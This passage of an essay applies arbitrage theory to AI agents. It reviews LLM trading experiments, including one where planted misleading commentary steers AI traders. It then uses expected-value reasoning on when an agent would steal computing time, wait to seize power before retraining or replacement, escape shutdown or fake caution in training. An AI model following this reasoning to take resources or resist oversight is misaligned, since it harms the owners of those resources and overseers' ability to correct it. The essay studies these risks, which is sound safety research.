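Gebele and Matthes used language models to compare the rules and had a person check a sample of the results. Both the person and the system wrongly classified the temperature contracts as equivalent.

The contracts on the 2024 presidential election also differed. Polymarket paid out when major news organisations declared a winner, and Kalshi paid out on who was inaugurated. Gebele and Matthes treat buying YES on Trump from Polymarket and NO from Kalshi as riskless, since anyone inaugurated would normally have been declared the winner first. They admit in a footnote that a candidate could conceivably take office after the media had called the race for someone else. If that candidate were Trump, neither contract would pay.

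The pair typically cost about 97 cents, and sometimes only 93. At 97 cents, the trade loses money on average if the chance of this outcome is more than 3 percent. The actual chance seems far lower, so a trader willing to settle on a single probability should have bought. But a cautious trader who could not rule out a 5 percent chance would have stayed away.

Differences in wording probably explain only part of the gaps between platforms. Gebele and Matthes checked the pairs they had classified as equivalent against the rules and, where possible, the actual results, and only the temperature contracts turned out not to be equivalent. Prices also disagree within Polymarket, where Gebele and colleagues showed that the payments were identical. Having to wait for a payout affects trades both between platforms and within Polymarket. Even so, traders who cannot be sure which pairs are safe have a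 reason to avoid many safe ones.

### Which doubts ability can remove

An AI agent could resolve much of the uncertainty about contracts by reading the rules more carefully than most people do. It would have noticed the two weather stations, and could have used past readings to estimate how often they disagree. If 300 similar pairs of contracts had all paid out as expected, the agent could also be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate for such pairs was below 1 percent.

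A disputed presidential election has no such record. A capable agent could narrow its range of probabilities by studying the law and past disputes, but it could not observe the same election 300 times.

Even when events repeat, more data doesn't always remove ambiguity. Epstein and Schneider imagine a long series of urns. A single coin toss decides whether every urn gets a black ball or every urn gets a white one. Each urn also contains either two or six other balls, half of them black and half white, and the player isn't told how that number varies from urn to urn. After enough draws, the player will know the colour of the common ball. If it is black, the chance of drawing black from the next urn is still either 67 percent, with two other balls, or 57 percent, with six. A ticket that pays $1 for a black ball therefore has a no-trade interval from 57 to 67 cents, and more draws won't close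 it if the urns follow no stable pattern.

Past data can also mislead when other agents adapt. The returns on published trading strategies fell by more than half after publication, so a trader relying on the original figures would have greatly overestimated the gain. Greater ability helps an agent predict rivals that have stayed the same, but it helps much less if they have improved too.

An agent's own actions can also make a gain uncertain. A trader with $10,000 can learn from past prices because its orders hardly move the market. A trader with $100 billion has few precedents for what will happen when it buys. Long-Term Capital Management's models, for example, underestimated the effect of the fund's own trades. Small trial purchases would reveal something about prices but little about how lenders, rivals and regulators would respond to a very large purchase. This uncertainty therefore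 grows with an agent's capital, while most frictions that depend on money weaken.

A thousand copies of an agent can read a thousand contracts, but they may all misread a clause in the same way. If each copy treats the others' agreement as confirmation, they will become more confident without becoming more accurate.

Doubt restrains an agent only if the agent is averse to it. An agent that acts on the average of its models will buy Dow and Werlang's asset at 2.00 no matter how wide its range of probabilities is. Greater ability would not necessarily make an agent more cautious, so its developers might have to train it to be. Even then, it would choose whatever seemed safest to it, and if its worst case were running out of computing power, caution could lead it to acquire more.

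The agent also has to recognise how uncertain it is. If it wrongly believed that q was between 0.54 and 0.56, it would buy at any price below 2.08, even if it strongly disliked unknown odds. AI agents have already mistaken real computer systems for simulations, and an agent that is certain it is in a simulation has no reason to worry about doing real damage.

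## How well AI traders close price gaps

Most models of arbitrage assume that traders are competent and that something else stops them from closing price gaps. AI traders may leave a gap open simply because they make mistakes. In many recent experiments, researchers have had language models trade in simulated markets. They usually set the asset's fundamental value themselves, so they can measure how far the market price ends up from it.

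### Errors that do not cancel out

If traders make unrelated mistakes, some buy too much while others buy too little, and the mistakes hardly affect the price. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, examined whether the mistakes of language models cancel out in this way. They split each trade into two parts:

order = λ × (fundamental value − price) + residual

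The first part is corrective, because it pushes the price towards fundamental value. The number λ measures how many more units an agent buys for each extra dollar of the gap between value and price. The residual is everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend or an analyst's opinion. If a share worth $120 trades at $100 and λ is 1.2, the corrective part is a purchase of 24 units. An agent that buys 30 units in this case has a residual of 6.

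A residual can be a sensible response to information, so it isn't always a mistake. Its effect on the price depends on whether other agents have similar residuals at the same time. Suppose N agents have residuals with variance σ², and the average correlation between any two of them is ρ. Then

variance of the average residual = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more agents join the market, but the second doesn't depend on the number of agents, so it sets a floor that adding more can't lower.

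Ross and colleagues estimated this floor by giving seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the price gap, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. A single model's residuals had a variance of 0.021, and the floor was 0.010. According to the formula, a thousand independent traders would reduce the variance to about 0.00002. A thousand traders as similar as these models would leave it at 0.010, so their average error would typically be about 22 times as large as that of the independent traders. This is an extrapolation, since they checked the formula only on groups of two to eight models.

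Two models' residuals were more closely correlated when both were more capable, as measured by a general knowledge test or users' ratings, neither of which tests trading skill. Whether the models came from the same company made no detectable difference, so buying models from several companies may not make their errors independent.

The 21 pairs are weaker evidence for this link with capability than 21 independent observations would be, because they come from only seven models and each model appears in six pairs. Some of the correlation may also reflect good judgment, since capable models might interpret the same analyst's report in the same reasonable way while weaker models respond more erratically.

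### Better prices, until everyone reads the same commentary

In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues replaced noise traders with language models in a simulated market. The asset's value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and fell to 90 after another third. Each agent saw the price and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the value. The market contained copies of one model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

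The price followed the value more closely as the share of AI traders grew. When every trader was an AI, the price was off by an average of 1.33 with Gemini, 1.69 with Haiku and 2.10 with Sonnet. Gemini had the smallest error because it traded most aggressively on any gap it saw, with a λ of about 1.5. Sonnet, the most capable of the three on general tests, traded most cautiously and had the largest error.

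Ross and colleagues then gave every agent eight pieces of market commentary to read in every round. All eight said that the estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 percent too high and that the agents should trade on a lower figure. With only AI traders, the average error rose to five to seven times its level with only noise traders. Harmless commentary with mixed messages had no such effect.

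If an asset's value jumps from 100 to 120 while its price is still 100, an agent should buy. But an agent that takes 25 percent off the estimate values the asset at 90, so it sells. Under harmless commentary, every order from all three models moved the price in the right direction. Under the misleading commentary, only 68 percent of Gemini's orders did, along with 54 percent of Haiku's and 42 percent of Sonnet's, which is worse than choosing at random.

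This experiment tests obedience as well as judgment, because the commentary included an instruction. It is also not obviously irrational for an agent to trust eight unanimous analysts over one unexplained number. The result still matters for real markets, where many AI traders may read the same news. A false report that fools one of them will probably fool the others, and adding more traders then makes the price less accurate.

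### Bubbles when the value is known

AI traders can also misprice an asset when none of their information is false. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) created markets of 20 agents that all used the same model. The markets ran for 20 periods. Each share paid an average dividend of 0.7 per period, and cash earned 5 percent interest. The experimenters bought back every share for 14 after the last period, and they told the agents outright in the instructions that a share was worth 14 at all times.

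Some of the 14 models traded at almost exactly the asset's value of 14 units. The typical error was less than a quarter of a unit for DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3, but more than 10 units for Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini. Averaged across all the models, the price rose above 14 in the early rounds and later came back down, as it often does in experiments with people.

The agents expected recent trends to continue. After a 10 percent rise, they raised their forecast of the total return over the next ten periods by about 4 percentage points. They were also more likely to sell shares that had risen since they bought them, a well-known bias among human investors. But the agents traded on their forecasts consistently, which people often fail to do, so a bad forecast had a larger effect on the price.

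Many agents seem to have known that the price was too high. Ouyang and Sui had another language model score the agents' written plans, and during bubbles the plans more often described buying an overpriced share to resell it later. They also somewhat more often mentioned the difficulty of selling before the others did. These agents resemble the arbitrageurs in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model more than traders who can't work out what a share is worth. The agents could not sell short, so one that wanted to bet against the bubble could sell only the shares it owned.

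The bubbles varied with the agents' instructions. The average price was about 17 under the ordinary instructions, about 22 under instructions that encouraged agents to follow trends, and below 15 under instructions to rely on fundamental value instead of past prices.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, found a similar variety in a market where agents make forecasts instead of placing orders. Six agents forecast the next price for 50 periods, and their forecasts determine the current one:

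price = (average forecast + 3)/1.05

Here, 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5 percent, which makes the asset's fundamental value 60. Four of the 15 models always produced bubbles, and another did so in 40 percent of runs. Prices in these bubbles often rose to many times the fundamental value. Three models (GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash) kept the price at or very near 60. The other seven formed no bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased. In the original experiment with people, five of six groups produced a bubble.

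Saxena and colleagues suggest that models of middling ability are the most prone to bubbles because they can extrapolate a trend but don't work out the fundamental value. In support of this, one model, Qwen3-14B, formed bubbles when it reasoned before answering but not when the researchers switched its reasoning off.

Mixing models made the outcome hard to predict. A market of six different models, only two of which formed bubbles on their own, produced a bubble in about half of 50 runs. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini did not hold the price at 60 in mixed markets. When the researchers put either one in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, it first forecast 60, then switched to following the trend.

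This is because agents earn money for forecasting the price accurately, and an agent that misses by more than 7 earns nothing. If five agents keep forecasting 70 and one keeps forecasting 60, which is what the asset is worth, the price settles at about 68. The five earn around nine-tenths of the maximum, and the one forecasting 60 earns nothing. Gemini 3 Flash earned more than the other agents by predicting what they would forecast, but it also made the price swings sharper.

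### Working out what other traders know

The agents in these markets knew the asset's value or could calculate it, but traders often know only part of the relevant information and have to infer the rest from prices. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, ran 1,772 prediction markets to test whether AI agents can do this. Three agents took turns trading a contract that paid £1 or nothing, depending on three yes-or-no facts. Together they always had enough information to know what it would pay.

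In one version, each of three agents knew one yes-or-no fact, and the contract paid £1 only if all three facts were "yes". If they are, the first agent sees its own "yes", thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the other two are also "yes", and moves the price to 25p. The second agent can infer that the first saw a "yes", since otherwise the price would be zero, and moves it to 50p. The third can then infer both of the other facts and moves the price to £1.

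The hardest version requires subtler reasoning. There are three facts, each trader knows a different two of them, and the contract pays if exactly two are "yes". Suppose all three are "yes", so the contract is worthless. Each trader sees two "yes"s but can't tell whether the third fact is also "yes". The first trader sets the price at 50p, which shows the others that it did not see two "no"s. The second trader leaves the price at 50p. If the fact it shares with the first trader had been "no", it would have known that the contract pays and raised the price. The third trader, who was missing that fact, can infer that it is "yes" and sell until the price is close to zero.

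The median market gave the right answer a probability of almost 1 in the two easiest versions, 0.73 in the version where all three facts had to be "yes", and 0.5 in the hardest, no better than a guess. The third trader in the hardest version could have made about £69 by correcting a price of 50p. An automated market maker accepted every order, so nothing stopped it from trading. The puzzle is a version of a famous one about people who can see everyone's hat but their own. When Galanis asked the models about the hat puzzle separately, they described it fairly accurately, but none seems to have recognised it in the market.

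Letting the agents post messages, giving them more rounds or telling them to think ahead made no detectable difference. More capable models did better on average, mainly because they less often drove the price to the wrong extreme. In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then among the most capable models. They did better than the older models in the three easier versions. In the hardest version they failed about as often, but tended to leave the price near 50p rather than at the wrong extreme. In experiments, people also rarely manage more than two steps of this kind of reasoning.

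### Haggling over a cent

Some AI traders fail to complete trades that would benefit them. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated an experiment that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers bargain over a good by posting offers that everyone can see. Each buyer has a maximum price and each seller a minimum, known only to that trader. If everything goes well, the traders make about six trades at around $2 and gain $7.50 in total per round.

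GPT-5.4 obtained between 36 and 67 percent of this gain, depending on the round, and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 58 and 83 percent. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did best, improving from 79 percent in the first round to 91 percent in the fifth. Smith's results do not include a comparable percentage, but his subjects' prices were much closer to $2 than the models' prices. In the fifth round, the typical distance from $2 was 3.5 percent for people, 11.7 percent for GPT-5.4 mini, and more for the other two models.

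The agents lost most of these gains by bargaining too slowly. They usually improved on the best offer by one cent, to keep as much profit as possible. Each round lasted at most 300 turns, or about 14 for each agent, and closing a one-dollar gap takes 100 one-cent steps. GPT-5.4 rarely accepted an offer until the gap had almost vanished, so many rounds ended before its buyers and sellers had traded. A longer limit might have allowed more trades, but the agents knew there was a limit on orders and could have accepted a profitable offer at any time.

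### Why the results differ

One experiment seems to show that AI traders correct prices, and another that they inflate bubbles. The results differ partly because it is easier to profit from knowing the true value in some markets than in others. In Ross and colleagues' market, agents see an estimate of the value in every round and a market maker always trades with them, so they only need to compare the estimate with the market maker's price. In Saxena and colleagues' market, an agent that relies on the true value loses money whenever the others ignore it. Galanis's agents have to deduce the value, while Struski and colleagues' agents bargain with each other and have no common value to discover.

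GPT-4o mini took part in both bubble experiments. It overpriced the asset by 26 percent on average as a forecaster and never produced a bubble, but as a trader it was typically wrong by more than 70 percent of the asset's value. The same model can therefore seem fairly steady or very unstable, depending on the rules of the market.

The choice of model matters at least as much. Ouyang and Sui found severe bubbles with Llama 3.1 and none with Llama 3.3, a later version of the same size. An older experiment by Thomas Henning and colleagues, which Galanis cites, found that language models priced an asset near its fundamental value where people produced bubbles. Because results vary so much between models, an experiment on one or two of them is weak evidence about AI traders in general.

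OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer generations of models than those named here. The bubble experiments relied mainly on models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Today's models would probably not misprice an asset whose value the instructions state. It is less clear that they would avoid the other failures, because more capable models sometimes did worse. Sonnet 4.6 was the most capable of the three models in Ross and colleagues' market but followed the misleading commentary furthest, and GPT-5.4 bargained less successfully than its smaller version.

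### Trading with real money

AI agents have also traded with real money, mostly in cryptocurrencies, where anyone can open an account for a program. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, surveyed projects that advertised AI investment agents between October 2024 and November 2025. Of ten leading projects they examined closely, only three actively traded with pooled funds. The others gave advice, ran simulations or followed passive strategies. Public records of the three projects' trades did not show whether a program or a person had made each trading decision.

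Yu and colleagues also studied 11 projects that managed a fund and sold their own token to the public. The funds had combined gains of $34.3 million, mostly on paper, while the 925,323 token holders had lost $191.7 million. The holders' losses came from speculating on tokens whose prices fell, so they don't show that the agents traded badly. One project, Axelrod, had a token with a peak market value of $22.7 million, although the fund it managed never held more than $2,244. Two of the three researchers work for Pantera Capital, which invests in cryptocurrencies, but their findings are unfavorable to the industry.

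Better evidence on trading skill comes from *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026). In February and March 2026, agents based on the model Qwen3-235B traded 12 highly speculative tokens for 21 days through 3,505 user-funded accounts. As a group, the agents showed no ability to predict which way prices would move. A second group, which traded from June to August mostly with simulated money at live prices, lost money and did worse than a benchmark of ordinary investors.

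Live contests attract more attention but are harder to learn from. In the best known, Alpha Arena, the company Nof1 gave six leading language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures without human help (*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, 2026). Such a contest produces only one result per model, so luck can easily decide the ranking. When Wang (2026) ran the same models repeatedly on past share prices in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, two runs of one model ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

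Wang's 91 runs covered six models from four companies. No agent in any run reliably earned more than its exposure to the overall market and to common investment styles would explain. The agents' choices did no better than shares picked at random from the same industry on the same day. The agents favoured companies with good news, but they earned just as much when Wang removed the headlines.

Better results for AI traders deserve some suspicion. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies that tested AI trading systems. Only 47 reported including trading costs, and only 50 reported separating the data in time to keep systems from using information about the test period. AI may still help professional investors. Galanis cites a study in which hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns 2 to 4 percent a year higher than funds that did not, although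 better-run funds may have been quicker to adopt it.

Most of these agents were trying to guess which asset would rise, which is much harder than noticing that two linked contracts have inconsistent prices. Their poor results are therefore consistent with the evidence that automated traders profit from gaps on Polymarket. But the results suggest that language models have not yet helped much to correct the prices of single assets, where no equivalent asset shows what the price should be.

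### Mistakes that look like frictions

AI traders may leave a price gap open by mistake or because a friction stops them from closing it. The two cases look the same from outside, but the difference matters for predicting what a better agent would do. A buyer that haggles until time runs out is making a mistake, since it faces no borrowing fee, margin call or rule against trading. A developer could correct that mistake with better training, or perhaps with one more sentence in the instructions, so any safety that depends on such mistakes could disappear with the next model.

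Some gaps in these experiments did not come from mistakes. An agent that buys an overpriced share to resell it at a higher price may be acting sensibly, and Gemini 3 Flash made money by joining a trend it had at first ignored. In these cases, greater ability helped the agent profit from other traders' errors but did not help correct the price.

AI traders can also create gaps for others to exploit. A large group of them whose valuation errors are correlated would affect prices much as the noise traders do in De Long and colleagues' model. An arbitrageur who bet against them would risk the next piece of commentary pushing them all further in the same direction. A trader who could plant that commentary would have a much safer bet. That trader could persuade the agents that a share worth $120 was worth only $90, buy the shares they sold, and hold them until the agents learned the truth.

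## From trades to other ways of gaining resources

Besides trading, an AI agent could gain resources by working for pay, persuading people to give it money or access, or taking things without permission. The frictions that hold back traders may restrain these actions too, but some of those frictions work quite differently outside markets.

### When an action pays

Suppose an action succeeds with probability p and brings the agent a gain of G. If the action fails, the agent loses L, and trying costs c either way. An agent that cares only about its average result will act if

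pG > (1 − p)L + c

A hypothetical agent has a 40 percent chance of using a stolen password to get $100,000 worth of computing time. Otherwise, it is caught and loses the $40,000 budget it already controls. The attempt costs $5,000 to prepare. The expected gain is $40,000 and the expected loss is $24,000, so after the cost of preparation the attempt is worth $11,000 on average. It stops being worthwhile if the chance of success falls below about 32 percent.

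Each of the main frictions in finance changes one of these terms.

| Friction in markets | Equivalent in the example | What changes | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap may widen before it closes | Someone may interrupt the attempt, so the chance of success is only 30 percent | p falls | −$3,000 |
| Investors withdraw money after a loss | The agent's principal would also cancel $20,000 of future funding | L rises | −$1,000 |
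| Borrowing shares costs a fee | Preparation costs $20,000 | c rises | −$4,000 |
| Buying pushes the price up | Only $70,000 worth of computing time is available | G falls | −$1,000 |
| Other traders may not act in time | The attempt needs another agent, which helps only 80 percent of the time | p falls | −$200 |
| The odds are unknown | The chance of success is between 25 and 55 percent, and the agent plans for the worst | The lowest plausible p replaces the best guess | −$10,000 |

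Any one of these changes makes the attempt unprofitable, but only because the original margin was small. If the computing time were worth $1 million, the agent would go ahead in every case.

By contrast, the agent can't recover the money it spent on searching by passing up an opportunity it has found. Search costs therefore affect how many opportunities it finds, but not which of them it takes.

Earning money usually puts little at risk, so L is small, but customers want only so much work, which limits G much as price impact does for trades. Persuasion takes little effort to try, although a failed attempt may make people trust the agent less. Theft can bring a large gain for little effort, and the main deterrent is the chance of getting caught and losing something.

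The rule compares acting with doing nothing, which is rarely the only alternative. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an encyclopedia-style article, gives the example of a traveller who could get to San Francisco with a $20,000 plane ticket or a $400 one. Similarly, an agent that could safely earn $15,000 in the time it takes to steal the computing time would do better to work. The comparison can also favour theft. The article also describes an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and could get some by trading with people. It would respect their property only if it couldn't make more paperclips by taking everything.

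### Waiting for better odds

An agent whose abilities are improving can also try later. If the chance of success in the example will rise from 40 to 60 percent within a year, the attempt will be worth $39,000 then, instead of $11,000 now. The agent should wait unless it sees more than a 72 percent chance of losing the opportunity in the meantime. Until it acts, it may behave just like an agent that has no interest in the computing time.

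An AI may have good reason to think it will lose the opportunity. *Can the AI afford to wait* points out that further training might change the AI's goal, or its developers might replace it with a newer model. It might therefore try to seize power while it is still fairly weak. An AI that expects to be replaced also has less to lose. If the agent in the example will soon lose its budget whatever it does, L is zero, and a 5 percent chance of success is enough to cover the cost of trying.

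*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns a fixed reward in every period but may be shut down at any time. It can seize control by giving up some reward once, after which nobody can shut it down. If the chance of shutdown is 1 percent per period and the AI values each period's reward 1 percent less than the one before, staying under human control is worth about 50 times one period's reward. Seizing control is worth 99 times that reward, minus the amount given up. The AI therefore seizes control if it has to give up less than about 49 periods' reward.

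Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds and that conditions never change, so the AI acts either immediately or never. If failure were possible and led to shutdown, even an attempt with no other downside would need a 51 percent chance of success. An AI that expected its odds to improve might then wait, much as Liu and Longstaff's investor holds back money to invest if the price gap widens.

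### Where the comparison with trading breaks down

Fear of loss makes trades smaller but seldom prevents them, because a trader can always buy just a few shares. Some other actions can't be scaled down. An AI can't copy half of its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to an outside server and expect that half to run. An agent that followed Kelly's rule would refuse even the favourable 60 percent coin if the smallest possible stake were half its wealth. Aversion to risk can thus prevent an all-or-nothing action. It protects less against small thefts, such as taking a few minutes of computing time on an idle machine.

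Exploiting a price gap shrinks it, whereas seizing a resource may make the next gain easier to get. One stolen password may lead to others, and extra computing power may help an agent find more weaknesses. G has to include the value of whatever a success makes possible. If the computing time in the example were worth only $10,000, the attempt would lose $25,000 on average. But if success opened up further opportunities worth another $80,000, the attempt would gain $7,000 on average. An agent would make the attempt if it planned more than one step ahead, but not otherwise.

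Closing a large price gap takes many traders, so the gap can stay open if most of them hold back. With other ways of gaining resources, such as breaking into a computer system, a single success may do serious harm. If 300 agents each make one independent attempt with a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95 percent. Attempts by copies of the same agent would probably not be independent, since one security measure could stop them all. The first failure might also alert the owners of other systems. Even so, a friction that restrains nine out of ten agents would keep many price gaps open but might not keep a valuable computer system safe.

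Owners also fight back. People who lose money to an arbitrageur may stop trading, but the owner of a computer system can change the passwords, call the police or have the agent shut down. This lowers p and raises L. But resistance can backfire if it doesn't depend on how the agent behaves. In Saklakov's model, raising the chance of shutdown from 1 to 5 percent per period makes remaining under human control much less attractive to the AI. The AI would then give up as much as 82 periods' reward to escape, compared with 49 before. Saklakov also argues that if an AI would lose nothing by attempting a takeover, and both sides know this, there can be no stable peace, and either people shut the AI down or it acts first.

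### Could an AGI grow rich by trading?

Trading might seem an obvious way for an artificial general intelligence (AGI) to build up resources, because it is legal and risks only the trader's own money. *Refactoring EMH* considers whether an AGI with almost unlimited computing power and all the public data on businesses could beat the market. The essay treats "no" as an implausible answer, although the efficient markets hypothesis implies it. Prices reflect what current traders can work out from the data, and an AGI could work out more. For example, it might combine scattered public records to predict the result of a drug trial.

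People who take this side sometimes suggest returns as high as 2 percent a day. With 250 trading days a year, this would turn $10,000 into $1.4 million after one year, $200 million after two, $28 billion after three and $4 trillion after four. Returns this high couldn't continue for long, because an AGI trading at that scale would move prices against itself. It could keep looking for other underpriced shares, but many price changes depend on events that no amount of intelligence could foresee.

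Losing traders would also drop out, and rivals with similar systems would compete for the same gains. The AGI might get around part of this problem by causing price movements as well as predicting them. Some investors already look for companies with hidden weaknesses, sell their shares short, and publish their findings. An AGI that could investigate thousands of companies at once might be very good at this, at least until other investors learned to expect it.

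Market efficiency therefore probably wouldn't stop the first AGI from turning a small sum into a large one. It would be more of an obstacle to growing an already large fortune, and much more of one if many traders had comparable systems. The poor trading results of recent AI agents don't settle whether an AGI could do this, because the debate is about systems that understand companies better than any existing trader.

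### Power as a means to almost any end

The decision rule requires a value for G, which depends on what the agent wants. G would be easier to estimate if power helped with nearly every goal, as the instrumental convergence thesis claims. To test this idea, Tarsney imagines an agent with random goals. The agent assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number for how much it wants that outcome, and every outcome is equally likely to get a high one. The agent's power is the range of lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability.

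Suppose one position allows every lottery that another position allows, and some others. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to choose the position with the wider range. The choice isn't certain, because the agent may have no use for the extra lotteries. But if the range is wider in every direction, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose that position, and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. Extra money, energy or computing power might come close to widening the range in every direction.

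Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In position B, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 25 percent, leaving the others at about 8 percent each. An agent that would be happy with any of nine outcomes prefers A, where it is sure to get one of them, but an agent that wants only one of the ten prefers B, where its chance is 25 percent instead of 11. We can't tell which position a random agent is more likely to choose without knowing which kind of goal is more common.

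This difficulty matters much less if an agent could get almost absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney expects such power to tempt most agents, unless they would have to give up a lot to seek it or already have very good prospects. Suppose an agent that does nothing has an equal chance of each of the ten outcomes, and a failed attempt leads to an outcome it doesn't want. An agent that wants only one of the ten will try for absolute power whenever its chance of success is above 10 percent, while an agent that would be happy with nine of them will try only when the chance is above 90 percent.

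Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis may have little predictive value in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute power and seeking more power is risky. He leaves open how often agents would seek power when their chance of success is limited and failure would leave them much worse off, which is the situation the decision rule describes. Answering that would require realistic assumptions about what AI agents want. But he also argues that people don't need a precise answer to be worried, since even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is alarming.

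### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his goals, but he doesn't try to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail. We can conclude little from a large G until we know p, L and c. To the reply that a superintelligent agent could get rich at little cost, Gallow answers that this already assumes something about the agent's desires, because a cost is something the agent doesn't want.

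Gallow also studies an agent with random desires, and finds that it is equally likely to prefer either of two actions. But he finds that it generally leans towards actions with more predictable results, actions that preserve its present desires, and actions that give it more choices later. Suppose it can take one prize today or wait and choose from nine others tomorrow. There is only a 10 percent chance that it wants the first prize most, so it will probably wait.

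Having more choices later isn't the same as staying alive or gaining resources. Gallow imagines a game in which an agent can stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again each time it survives. A random agent leans towards playing, because stopping ends the game.

Probably the best reply came from a reader of Gallow's draft, who argued that nearly all the best plans could begin in the same way even if any two complete plans are equally likely to suit a random agent. The reader imagined an agent with time for a million small changes to the world. If it spent its first step improving its technology instead, every later change would be ten times as large. Gallow replied that new technology may give the agent more plans to choose from but also makes their results less predictable, and that he didn't know which effect would be stronger. The reader then proposed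 a version in which the results are certain and the agent has the same number of actions either way, but better technology still lets it change the world much more.

Whether this rescues the thesis depends on how an agent's desires are related. In Gallow's model, an agent that loves one outcome may hate a very similar one, so being able to go ten times as far in any direction gives it no advantage. But if an agent wants more of something, whether paperclips or healthy patients, larger changes help it get more. People would often give an AI goals like this, which favours the reader. The example still makes improving technology very easy, since it takes one step in a million and can't fail.

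*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the dispute over random desires. It argues from premises about an AI's persistence that the possibility of human override is a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal. But it concedes to Gallow that a prediction requires knowing the size of an incentive as well as its direction.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) extends Gallow's criticism. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with such values would count the harm to others as part of c. Thorstad adds that an agent may pursue some power but far less than it would need to disempower humanity, so the argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim than the usual thesis.

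Thorstad also criticises attempts to predict what agents want by counting possible goals. A theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021 implies that most goals favour avoiding shutdown, because shutdown is a single state with no further options. Thorstad replaces this state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent can do nothing but count sheep. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour entering the network and never leaving. If a sensible agent would see little difference between counting sheep and being shut down, then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

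Thorstad also argues that training doesn't produce goals at random, and that a capable agent with reasonably good training data would probably learn that disempowering people is wrong. This is a fair objection to treating an AI as a random agent. But the argument for catastrophic risk that Tarsney examines requires only that developers can't be very confident, before releasing an agent, that they have removed a tendency to seek power. If developers release many agents, a rare training failure could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

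### Goals that a little can satisfy

An agent's attitude to risk depends on how much it values each extra unit of what it gains. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) compares two AIs with unintended goals. Each has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe and will end up with nothing if it fails. One values every extra unit of resources equally, so people would have to offer it more than half the universe to make it cooperate. The other values each extra dollar less than the one before. Its utility is

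u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is its wealth in dollars. This rises quickly at first but never exceeds 1, even for the whole universe. The AI will cooperate for a promise of about $394, although it sees only a 51 percent chance that people will keep the promise. The utility of $394 is about 0.98, and 51 percent of that is slightly more than 50 percent of 1.

The same AI with 0.000001 in the formula instead of 0.01 would cooperate for about $3.94 million. In small deals, however, it would seem almost indifferent to risk. It would see little difference between a certain $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing. It would therefore be hard to predict from its trades how cautious it would be about a takeover.

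*Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AIs to have this kind of utility function and paying them for their work, so that they have something to lose. It suggests that a similar attitude to resources is one reason people rarely try to take over the world. The deal fails if the AI thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than people are to pay it. Too much risk aversion can also make small thefts attractive. With 0.1 in the formula, the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success than cooperate for a 51 percent chance of $394.

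An agent may take more risks when it has many copies. Suppose an AI prefers a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. If a hundred copies each took the gamble independently and cared only about their total, they would end up with more than $4,000 about 97 percent of the time. Many agents that would refuse one such gamble would accept a hundred. An agent with the utility function above that refuses one would also refuse any number of independent gambles of the same kind, which is one reason *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends that function.

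An AI with a modest goal can still want a lot of resources. Arbital describes an AI that wants only to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible. It would still build fortresses to protect the button and store energy to repair it. If the button is already 99 percent safe, the AI has little reason to attempt a takeover that would put the button at risk, because the attempt would need a more than 99 percent chance of success. But it would take any extra resources it could get safely.

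It isn't clear how well developers could give an AI the attitude to risk they want. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to avoid risk in low-stakes gambles. Its caution carried over substantially, but imperfectly, to gambles with astronomically high stakes. Developers can't safely test an AI's caution by giving it a real chance to take over the world, and an AI with more ambitious goals might pretend to be cautious during training.

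## What AI agents do when an unauthorised gain is within reach

Researchers can leave a small forbidden gain within an AI agent's reach and count how often the agent takes it. In most recent experiments, agents usually did not take such gains. This may be because a friction made taking the gain unprofitable, because the agent did not notice the gain or could not take it, or because training had made the agent unwilling.

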